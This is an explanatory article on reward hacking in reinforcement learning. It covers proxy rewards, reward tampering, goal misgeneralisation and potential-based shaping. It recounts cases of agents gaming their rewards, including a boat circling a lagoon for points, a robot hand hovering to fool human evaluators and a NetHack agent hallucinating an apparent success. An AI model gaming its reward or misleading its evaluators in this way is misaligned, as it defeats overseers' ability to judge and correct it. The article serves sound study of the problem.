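# Reward hacking and misspecified reward functions in reinforcement learning

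## What is a reward function, and how can it be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives in future. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function, and someone has to write it. For a video game, the designer can use the score. For chess, the usual choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

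Reward hacking occurs when a system increases its reward through behaviour its designer did not want. Researchers have reported it in simulated robots, video games and, more recently, language models. It usually happens because the designer writes down something a computer can calculate that is close to, but not the same as, what they want. The learning algorithm then finds behaviour that scores well on what the designer wrote.

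### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates all the parts that matter here.

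A *state* $s$ is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the vacuum's position, its charge, and which patches of floor are dirty. An *action* $a$ is something the vacuum can do in that state, such as driving forward or running the brush. The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the vacuum drives at a rug, for example, it might have a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of getting stuck in the fringe. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the vacuum got there. The *reward* $R(s, a, s')$ is the number the vacuum receives for one step, such as 1 for each patch cleaned and 0 otherwise.

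Rewards arrive over time, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a late one counts. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a patch cleaned two steps from now counts 0.81. Designers set $\gamma$ below 1 when a task has no fixed end, because, as *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes, this keeps the total bounded. That total is the *return*:

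$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

If the vacuum drives for two steps and then cleans two patches, its rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and its return is 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Go to the dock when the charge is low, otherwise to the nearest dirt" is a policy. Its *value* from a state is the return it earns from there on average, since chance plays a part in what happens:

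$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,]$$

For the vacuum, the value of standing in the hall is the discounted number of patches it can expect to clean from there. The *Q-value* is the same kind of average for one particular first action, with the policy in charge afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[\,R(s, a, s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,]$$

An *optimal policy* has the highest possible value from every state. Write $Q^*$ for the Q-values that go with it; then choosing the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state is itself optimal:

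$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a)$$

Suppose the vacuum stands in the hall with enough charge for one errand. One dirty patch lies right under it, and cleaning that patch has a Q-value of 1 and ends the run. Two dirty patches lie in the kitchen, two steps away past the rug. Getting stuck ends the run with nothing, so the kitchen trip has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.539, or about 1.39, and the optimal policy goes to the kitchen. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduces the trip's Q-value to 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.34, so the optimal policy cleans the hall and stops, even though the reward per patch is the same. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification too, and a careless choice of it can change which behaviour is optimal.

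The Q-values depend only on the rewards, the transitions and the discount factor. The calculation does not take into account whether the home is clean, or anything else the designer had in mind.

### The proxy and the true reward

The *true reward* is the function that would express what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the function used to train the system. *Reward misspecification* is any difference between the two that can change which behaviour is preferred. Doubling every reward, for example, is not misspecification, because it doesn't change how policies are ranked.

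Designers often train on a proxy because the goal is hard to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose camera sees only part of the office. The designer might reward the robot for having few messes in view, but then a robot with its camera off gets a perfect score. The paper notes that, in principle, some reward function of the robot's observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective, but that this function often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice. Measuring the goal well can also take too long. The designer might care how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but no one can supply that judgement for every training run. It is much easier to record whether the user looks pleased on walking in.

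A goal can also be easy to observe but hard to write down. A reward for moving a box across a room gives an agent no reason to avoid breaking a vase in the way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the electrical socket, the paint on the wall, and too many other things to list would need penalties too. Designers can instead ask people to judge examples of behaviour and fit a reward function to their judgements. But the fitted function is still an approximation, and Skalse and colleagues warn that optimising it can be dangerous for that reason.

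The last common reason is the speed of learning. A delivery robot might earn a point only when it reaches an address a thousand steps away. If it starts by driving at random, it will almost never earn a point, and until it does, the learning algorithm has little to learn from. The designer may therefore have the right reward but be unable to train the robot with it.

A proxy usually looks good when the designer picks it, but problems arise when it is optimised. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary metrics broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. The popular wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. Amodei and colleagues give the example of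 a cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more of the office, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of work done. But if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The designer saw the correlation among robots that were cleaning, but training searches a far larger set of behaviours, where nobody had checked whether the correlation held.

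### Two places where the error gets in

Sometimes the reward for the task itself is wrong from the start, as with the camera count and the bleach meter. The designer has no better reward function to compare it with, and the proxy return can rise throughout training even when the agent is doing the wrong thing, so someone has to look at the agent's behaviour to find the problem.

In other cases the task reward is right, but the designer introduces an error by adding to it. *Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards so that the system learns faster, for instance a small bonus for each step towards the delivery address. The learning algorithm adds all the rewards together, without distinguishing the extra ones from the task reward. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives a chess example in which a program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture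 them even when doing so loses the game. In 1998, a system controlling a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because of a bonus for progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) already treated such failures as well-known "bugs" with a common mathematical cause.

The two errors call for different remedies. With a bad shaping bonus, the designer still has the original reward and can measure the damage by scoring the trained policy on it. Before training, the designer can also try to prove or disprove that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. With a wrong task reward, proof is much harder because the designer would have to compare the proxy with a function that nobody has written. A single reward function can easily contain both errors.

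### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. Many authors call it specification gaming. A proxy can be misspecified, meaning that it differs from the true reward, without any policy hacking it. Even a badly misspecified reward can remain harmless if no learning algorithm ever reaches the behaviour on which the two functions disagree. A policy can also hack a reward without being optimal for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues stress that many known cases involve such policies, which is one reason their formal definition requires only that some change of policy raises expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

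*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a recent survey, sorts cases by what the designer would have to repair. In the first kind, the reward function $R$ rewards the wrong thing. In the second, $R$ is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a glitch that lets the system skip the challenge, so the fault lies in the transitions of the MDP. Both kinds are reward hacking, and the survey calls the boundary between them fuzzy because rewards and environment together specify the task.

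Failure to learn is the simplest of three things that people often confuse with reward hacking. A vacuum that spins in a corner and cleans nothing scores badly on both the true reward and the proxy. It is worth checking whether strange behaviour earned any reward before blaming the reward function.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They exclude gaming a reward function. They divide tampering into interference with the function itself, such as rewriting the code that computes the score, and interference with the information that reaches the function. They illustrate the first kind with a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable system could in principle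 use to set its own score. They compare reward tampering to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat.

Amodei and colleagues instead count this kind of interference, which they call "wireheading", as one form of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering as a special case of hacking. They call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise the effects of tampering if the state description included them. The distinction is hard to apply to the robot with its camera off, which Amodei and colleagues use as a standard case of hacking but which also fits Everitt and colleagues' description of interference with the function's inputs.

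The distinction between gaming and tampering is still useful because the two need different remedies. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model would in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. If a system can overwrite its score, improving the formula for the score achieves little. Designers have to prevent tampering through how they build the system and what they let it access.

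The third is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong thing from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order in a simulated 3D world. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered capably around the obstacles but collected one penalty after another, even though past reward was among its inputs. The reward function had only ever rewarded the right order. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was ordinary incompetence rather than goal misgeneralisation.

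During training, the only bot present was the one that knew the order, so following it earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order. Many goals can fit the same training record, and the reward function cannot distinguish between them if they earn the same reward in every training situation. Unlike a reward-hacking policy, which earns high proxy reward while it misbehaves, the sphere-visiting agent was losing points under the same reward function that had trained it.

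That test only works if someone knows what reward the function would have given, and sometimes no one does. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human ratings, as a possible example of faulty generalisation, because it gave informative answers even to harmful questions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this reading speculative and gives a misspecified reward as the alternative. The reward was at fault if the raters had rewarded such answers, whereas the generalisation was at fault if such questions never came up in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that both faults can occur in one system.

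### How reward hacking became a named problem

Stories of systems getting high scores in unintended ways had circulated for years, mostly as curiosities, before Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed "avoiding reward hacking" in June 2016 as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They sorted the five by where the design process goes wrong. Reward hacking and harmful side effects come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too much effort to evaluate often. Unsafe exploration and unfamiliar conditions can cause accidents even when the objective is right.

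*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that bad reward functions have general causes worth studying, because even careful designers run into them. These causes include partial observation, Goodhart's law and feedback. For example, an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks reflect the type size more than the ad. The argument seems right, though in 2016 it was more a prediction than a finding. The paper conceded that in relatively simple systems the problems might not occur, or that designers could correct them during development without much harm. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), described all five of its safety problems as "minor issues today".

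The term "reward hacking" spread faster than research on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the original paper's list of problems a commonly cited taxonomy, but in 2022 Skalse and colleagues knew of only one earlier peer-reviewed paper specifically about reward hacking, and it had come out that same year.

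## What went wrong in the classic experiments?

Much of the evidence for reward hacking consists of individual cases, a few of which appear in nearly every discussion of the subject. The mistakes behind them differ. Some designers rewarded progress but forgot to penalize moving backward. Others used an existing score as a proxy for the goal, relied on a judge who could be fooled by appearances, or trained the system in an environment with a flaw it could exploit.

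### Progress pays and going back is free

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

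On a circle like that, the bicycle moves toward the goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. It was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, so every lap earned a reward and brought it back to where it could earn the same reward again. Riding straight to the goal would have earned the reward for each stretch of ground only once.

Toryn Klassen, in a 2016 lecture on the shaping paper by Ng and colleagues, reduced the problem to four positions in a row with the goal just past the last one. The agent loses 1 point for every move except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. With a bonus of 3 points for each move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, the agent loses nothing by postponing the 100 points, so it can always raise its total by stepping forward and back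 once more before finishing.

With discounting, the answer depends on γ. From the first position, the direct trip and endless shuttling back and forth are worth

$$V_{\text{direct}} = 2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^3, \qquad V_{\text{shuttle}} = \frac{2 - \gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

At γ = 0.99 the direct trip is worth about 103 and shuttling about 51, so the bonus does no harm. At γ = 0.999 the trip is worth about 106 and shuttling about 501, so shuttling is optimal. As with the vacuum cleaner, the optimal behaviour depends on the discount factor.

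Knox and Stone found a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where people gave the reward. Human trainers tend to give positive reward, and when the discount factor is high, this bias creates what Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", loops that can give an agent more reward than finishing the task. The fix for the bicycle is to subtract as much reward for each step back as the agent received for the step forward. Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem.

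Ng and colleagues also reported the case of a soccer robot. Its designers wanted it to play well, so they rewarded it for touching the ball, which a team needs in order to score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly, which earned the reward far more often than playing soccer would have.

Twenty years later, the same mistake turned up in the video game StarCraft II. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research benchmark from 2019, a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small army, which is supposed to destroy its enemy quickly. The designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. But one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told *AI Finds A Way* that the agents would pass up killing a Protoss unit, wait for its shield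 to recover, and shoot the shield down again.

Agents can earn more reward by repeatedly attacking an enemy whose shield recharges than by killing it, because a kill is rewarded only once. The recharging shield undoes the agents' progress, just as riding away from the goal undid the bicycle's, and in both cases the reward function had no penalty for lost progress.

### A score in place of the goal

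CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the company included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

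The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not earn as many points. Finishing the race would have ended the scoring, while circling let the agent keep collecting points from the same targets.

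*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. The bicycle also went in circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm had written its bonus to reward progress towards a goal that they had also specified. OpenAI used a score that the game's makers had designed to entertain people, and had no separate reward for finishing. If that score was the whole task reward, there was no original reward to recover by removing the points for targets.

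*AI Finds A Way* also argues that with a different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the boat agent would probably not have learned to circle, and OpenAI's assumption about the score might have held. It concludes that a designer can't tell whether a reward function is safe without studying the environment.

The same substitution occurred in a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, described by Krakovna and colleagues, with a reward the researchers wrote themselves. A robot arm had to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises its bottom face, but so does turning it upside down, and the arm flipped the block instead of stacking it.

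If the two blocks were equally tall, the flipped face was exactly as high as it would have been after a proper stack. Flipping therefore only had to earn more reward than the arm's other early attempts and be easier than stacking to find by trial and error. To stack the blocks, the arm would have had to grasp the red one, lift it, line it up and let go, and many partial attempts at this earn little or nothing under this reward.

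Krakovna and colleagues say that a fuller reward would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to write but hard to think of beforehand, because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this too rarely to learn from it, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which counts such things as monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. *AI Finds A Way* reports that many of the high-scoring agents at a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Going deeper also earned points, but it presumably brought a greater risk of dying and earning no more.

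### A fooled evaluator

Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could have seen that it wasn't racing. OpenAI suggested in its 2016 post that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Six months later, researchers described a system that learned its reward from human judgements, and one of the robots trained with it failed in a new way.

A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. A person compared short video clips and chose the clip from each pair in which the hand seemed closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward function from those choices. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

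The evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. In a flat image, a hand in front of a ball can look just like a hand grasping it, so the evaluators preferred clips of hovering to clips of clumsy but genuine attempts. The inferred reward function gave hovering a high value, and further training produced more of it. Hovering was also much easier to learn, because it required none of the fine motor control that grasping does. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

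The evaluators wanted the right behaviour, and the reward function may have matched their answers well. The error came from what the camera showed them. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish this from a learned reward that generalises poorly, which designers can correct by collecting more feedback. More feedback through the same camera would probably have reinforced the hand's behaviour, because the evaluators would have kept approving it.

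A program that checks for success can make the same kind of error as a person. One case newly documented in *AI Finds A Way* comes from 2024, when Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a NetHack character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Reaching the Oracle requires fighting, managing supplies and surviving several levels of monsters, and earlier methods had often failed. The researchers used a language model's output about what counts as progress in NetHack to build an additional reward, and their agent reached a success rate of 40 percent, higher than any earlier method.

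The agent never left the first level. It spent its time hunting for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. In NetHack, this makes the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen looks like a different, randomly chosen monster at each step. Often, one of them eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment's success test checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded the task as complete.

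The agent could pass the test by eating one monster and waiting near others, while the intended route went through at least three dangerous levels. Judged by its success rate alone, the agent would have looked like a breakthrough. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found the trick, and the researchers speculated that their agent found it because it explored more of the game. One case is not enough to show whether better learners generally find more loopholes, and researchers have since tested that question with controlled experiments on model size.

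### Flaws in the simulator and the laboratory

In other cases, the training environment was flawed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk. Instead, it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics permitted.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom by having it practise in an imitation of the game. The imitation was a neural network trained to predict what would happen next in Doom, which can take much less computation than running the game itself. The agent's reward was its score in the imitation. In some early runs, it learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

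Those movements pushed the neural network into situations unlike the ones it had learned from, where its predictions were wrong. A policy that exploits these errors scores well in the imitation but fails in the real game. The designer can expose the problem immediately by running the policy in the real game, a simple check that the boat's designers lacked.

The StarCraft benchmark had a similar flaw. Jakob Foerster, another researcher on the project, described early experiments without the reward for damage, in which the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. Once they crossed the boundary, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought fairly well, which earned the agents their reward. Leaving the area was much easier to learn than coordinating an army. Because the rewards were rising, the team had thought that the agents were learning to win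 small battles.

The team changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer stepped in. The team could also have subtracted points whenever that player stepped in, and *AI Finds A Way* notes that it would then have classified the example as a case of faulty rewards.

Bird and Layzell (2002) produced the evolved radio with an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. Such an algorithm scores many candidate designs and makes new ones by varying the best. The score, called fitness, plays the same role as a reward. Their candidates were real electronic circuits, not simulations, on a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave at that frequency. Engineers normally use capacitors to set the frequency of such a circuit, but Bird and Layzell deliberately left them out to see what the algorithm would use instead.

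The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for matching the target frequency, and for holding that frequency steadily. Bird and Layzell rewarded even noise to give the search a place to start. One circuit reached a near-perfect score, but on an oscilloscope they saw that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The algorithm had built a radio receiver, with the metal tracks on the board acting as an antenna and the circuit amplifying radio waves from nearby computers in the laboratory.

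The circuit scored well because the test sampled its output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz wave. Some signals in the air were stable enough over that period to pass for an oscillator's output. The partial credit for noise also helped because, long before any circuit produced the right frequency, it favoured circuits that amplified whatever they picked up.

This case could be classed as a faulty score, because a longer sample might have exposed the receiver, or as a faulty environment, because a shielded room might have prevented it. Bird and Layzell could not have found the problem by checking their circuit diagrams, because the diagrams did not include the computers that supplied the signal.

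Misspecified rewards can also put physical machines at risk. In a 2022 study by Degrave and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning system controlled the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, in Switzerland. The reward reflected the goal of holding the hot plasma stable. The controller succeeded in part by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, the physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again because they feared the machine would break.

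The controller used the extra coils because they helped keep the plasma stable and the reward did not penalize wear. A human engineer would have known to leave them alone without being told. The team removed the coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without straining the coils.

### How much can anecdotes establish?

When Krakovna and colleagues published their article in April 2020, their list contained about 60 examples, gathered from older lists and researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, has 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, mostly in the words of the people who did the experiments. Krakovna co-wrote both collections, and some cases, including the boat and the gripper, appear in both, so adding the two totals would overcount the failures. The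 26 anecdotes also include successes, such as the unexpected move that helped DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in one of their 2016 games.

The collections show that reward hacking happens and that the same failures recur in unrelated systems. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly, and some of them grew into tall towers that covered the distance by falling over. In 2019, reinforcement learning produced a closely related trick in a different simulator. The search methods had little in common, so it is hard to blame any one algorithm. The range of tasks also suggests that no one algorithm is at fault. In one of the new anecdotes, a system playing Pokémon was rewarded for seeing unfamiliar screens, and it stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing them.

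These cases don't show how often reward hacking occurs. The call for contributions to *AI Finds A Way* asked for stories in which an AI system had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". The authors also contacted researchers who they thought might have a suitable story, and then chose among the submissions. This is a sensible way to collect instructive cases, but it leaves out the training runs in which the reward worked as intended, which we would need to count to calculate a rate.

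Selection can also hide failures. A researcher who notices a bad reward, changes one line and starts again usually has no reason to publish what happened. The StarCraft stories went undocumented for years even though the benchmark became popular. Duller failures are less likely to be collected, and failures that nobody noticed can't be. The published cases therefore probably make reward hacking look stranger than it usually is, and we can't infer from their number how common it is.

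Even with complete records, researchers would have to agree on what to count. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the aim is to test a learning algorithm, finding a loophole is a sign that the algorithm works. They say no objective way exists to separate undesirable solutions from brilliant ones. Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move. After they removed the rule that ended a run when the robot fell, it fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. *AI Finds A Way* calls this an exploit, but it was also the kind of unusual gait the researchers were looking for.

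Details also change as people retell the stories. *AI Finds A Way* set out to verify its anecdotes, yet it describes CoastRunners as an Atari game from a standard research collection, whereas OpenAI says it trained the agent through Universe, its own software for running games and other programs. The slip doesn't affect the lesson, but it shows how much depends on a single original account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which classifies the boat as a specification failure, also lists only OpenAI's report. That report gives an average score but doesn't say how many agents OpenAI trained or how many of them found the lagoon.

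## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved which changes to the reward function of an MDP always leave its optimal policies unchanged, so a designer doesn't have to guess from past failures whether a new shaping reward is safe. The designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, and can add a shaping reward built from a *potential*, a number Φ(s) assigned to each state. The proof also shows that any other change may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer can assume more about the MDP.

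*Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes updated in 2025, traces an earlier, similar result to Porteus in 1975, who called it the transformation method. The 1999 paper added a partial converse, the claim that no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### A bonus for every step right

The row of four positions that illustrated the bicycle's problem can also illustrate the remedy, with simpler rewards. The positions form a corridor, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a goal just past position 4. The agent can step left or right. Stepping right from position 4 takes it into the goal, earns 10 points and ends the run. Every other step earns nothing, and a wall keeps the agent in place if it tries to step left from position 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

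The best policy is to walk right. Its value is 10 at position 4, and each position further back multiplies that value by 0.9, giving 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at positions 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to learn faster and adds a bonus of b points for every step right, with nothing for a step left. An agent at position 4 can enter the goal, which is now worth 10 + b. Or it can step left, step right, and go on like that forever. The steps left earn nothing and the steps right earn b each, so the total is

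$$0.9b + 0.9^3b + 0.9^5b + \dots = \frac{0.9b}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{0.9b}{0.19} \approx 4.74b$$

Shuttling is better when 4.74b exceeds 10 + b, that is, when b is above about 2.68. With a bonus of 3, entering the goal is worth 13 and shuttling is worth about 14.2. With that bonus, an agent that starts at position 1 walks right three times, as the designer intended, but turns back at the last position before the goal.

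A smaller bonus would have been harmless here, but to find a safe size, the designer had to know the value of the goal, the discount factor and the most rewarding loop. In all but small tasks, nobody knows all three before training.

### A bonus that cancels

Ng and colleagues define a shaping reward as potential-based if the extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

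The agent trains on R + F instead of R. A sensible potential Φ is higher in states that the designer believes are closer to success. For balancing a pole on a cart, *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) suggests the negative of the pole's angle from upright. The theorem doesn't require a sensible potential, so even a poor choice of Φ leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

In the corridor, let the potential be 0, 3, 6 and 9 at positions 1 to 4, and 0 at the goal. The goal's potential must be 0 because the run ends there, so no later step could cancel it. Moving right from positions 1, 2 and 3 now earns 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1. Moving left from positions 2, 3 and 4 loses 3, 3.3 and 3.6, which is more than moving right earns. Entering the goal earns the usual 10 minus position 4's potential of 9.

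From position 4, entering the goal is therefore worth 1. One round of shuttling earns −3.6 on the way out and 2.1 a step later on the way back, so the round is worth −3.6 + 0.9 × 2.1 = −1.71. Shuttling forever is worth −1.71/0.19 = −9. Without shaping, entering was worth 10 and shuttling 0. Shaping lowers both values by 9, so entering is still worth 10 more than shuttling.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along any run. Written out, the discounted total over T steps is

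$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the two ends of the run are left. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) explains this in single steps, with the agent losing on leaving a state whatever it gained for entering it. The last term is zero if the run ends at the goal, where the potential is zero, and it shrinks towards zero with $\gamma^T$ if the run goes on forever. Either way, the agent collects −Φ(s₀) in total, and it doesn't choose where it starts.

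Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to lift a load against gravity depends on its starting and final heights, not on the route between them. In their version of calculus, which includes the discount factor, the shaping reward is the gradient of the potential.

They also point out that the last term disappears only if Φ is bounded. Φ is always bounded when the number of states is finite, but it may not be in an endless corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose Φ(s) is $1/\gamma^s$, which grows without limit. Each step right then earns $\gamma \cdot \gamma^{-(s+1)} - \gamma^{-s} = 0$, so an agent that walks right forever collects no shaping reward. An agent that stays at position 0 loses 1 − γ on every step, which adds up to −1 after discounting. The shaping reward therefore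 favours walking over standing still, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Parr notes that people sometimes drop the γ from the formula. He explains that, in the undiscounted case, a shaping reward should add up to zero around every loop, so that an agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) meets that condition, and the fix for the bicycle is such a difference.

With discounting, using the plain difference in potential, without the γ, can change the best policy. Suppose the potential rises by 5 at each position, so that it is 15 at position 4, and is still 0 at the goal. Entering the goal from position 4 is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, with or without the γ. Without it, shuttling between positions 4 and 3 gives rewards that alternate between −5 and +5, with a discounted total of −5/1.9, or about −2.6, so the agent stays out of the goal. With the γ, shuttling is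 worth −15, so the agent enters. If the potential rose by only 3 per position, the agent would enter the goal even without the γ, so a designer could leave it out many times before the omission caused any trouble.

### Why the ranking of actions survives

The cancelling sum deals with whole runs. To prove the theorem for every state and action at once, and with chance in the transitions, it is easier to start from the Bellman equation, which every optimal Q-value satisfies:

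$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\big]$$

The value of an action is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, averaged over the places the step might lead. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

$$Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s', a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

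Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum is legitimate because it is the same number for every action a′. The first three terms in the square brackets are the shaped reward, R + F. Writing $\hat{Q}(s, a)$ for $Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s)$ gives

$$\hat{Q}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the MDP with the shaped reward. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, that equation has only one bounded solution, so $\hat{Q}$ must be the optimal Q-value under the shaped reward. Shaping has lowered the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The argument also works in reverse, so the two MDPs have exactly the same optimal policies.

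The table gives the optimal Q-values for the corridor, with stepping left before the slash and stepping right after it.

| Position | Task reward alone | With a bonus of 3 per step right | With the potential 0, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 / 7.29 | 16.64 / 18.49 | 6.56 / 7.29 |
| 2 | 6.56 / 8.10 | 16.64 / 17.21 | 3.56 / 5.10 |
| 3 | 7.29 / 9.00 | 15.49 / 15.79 | 1.29 / 3.00 |
| 4 | 8.10 / 10.00 | 14.21 / 13.00 | −0.90 / 1.00 |

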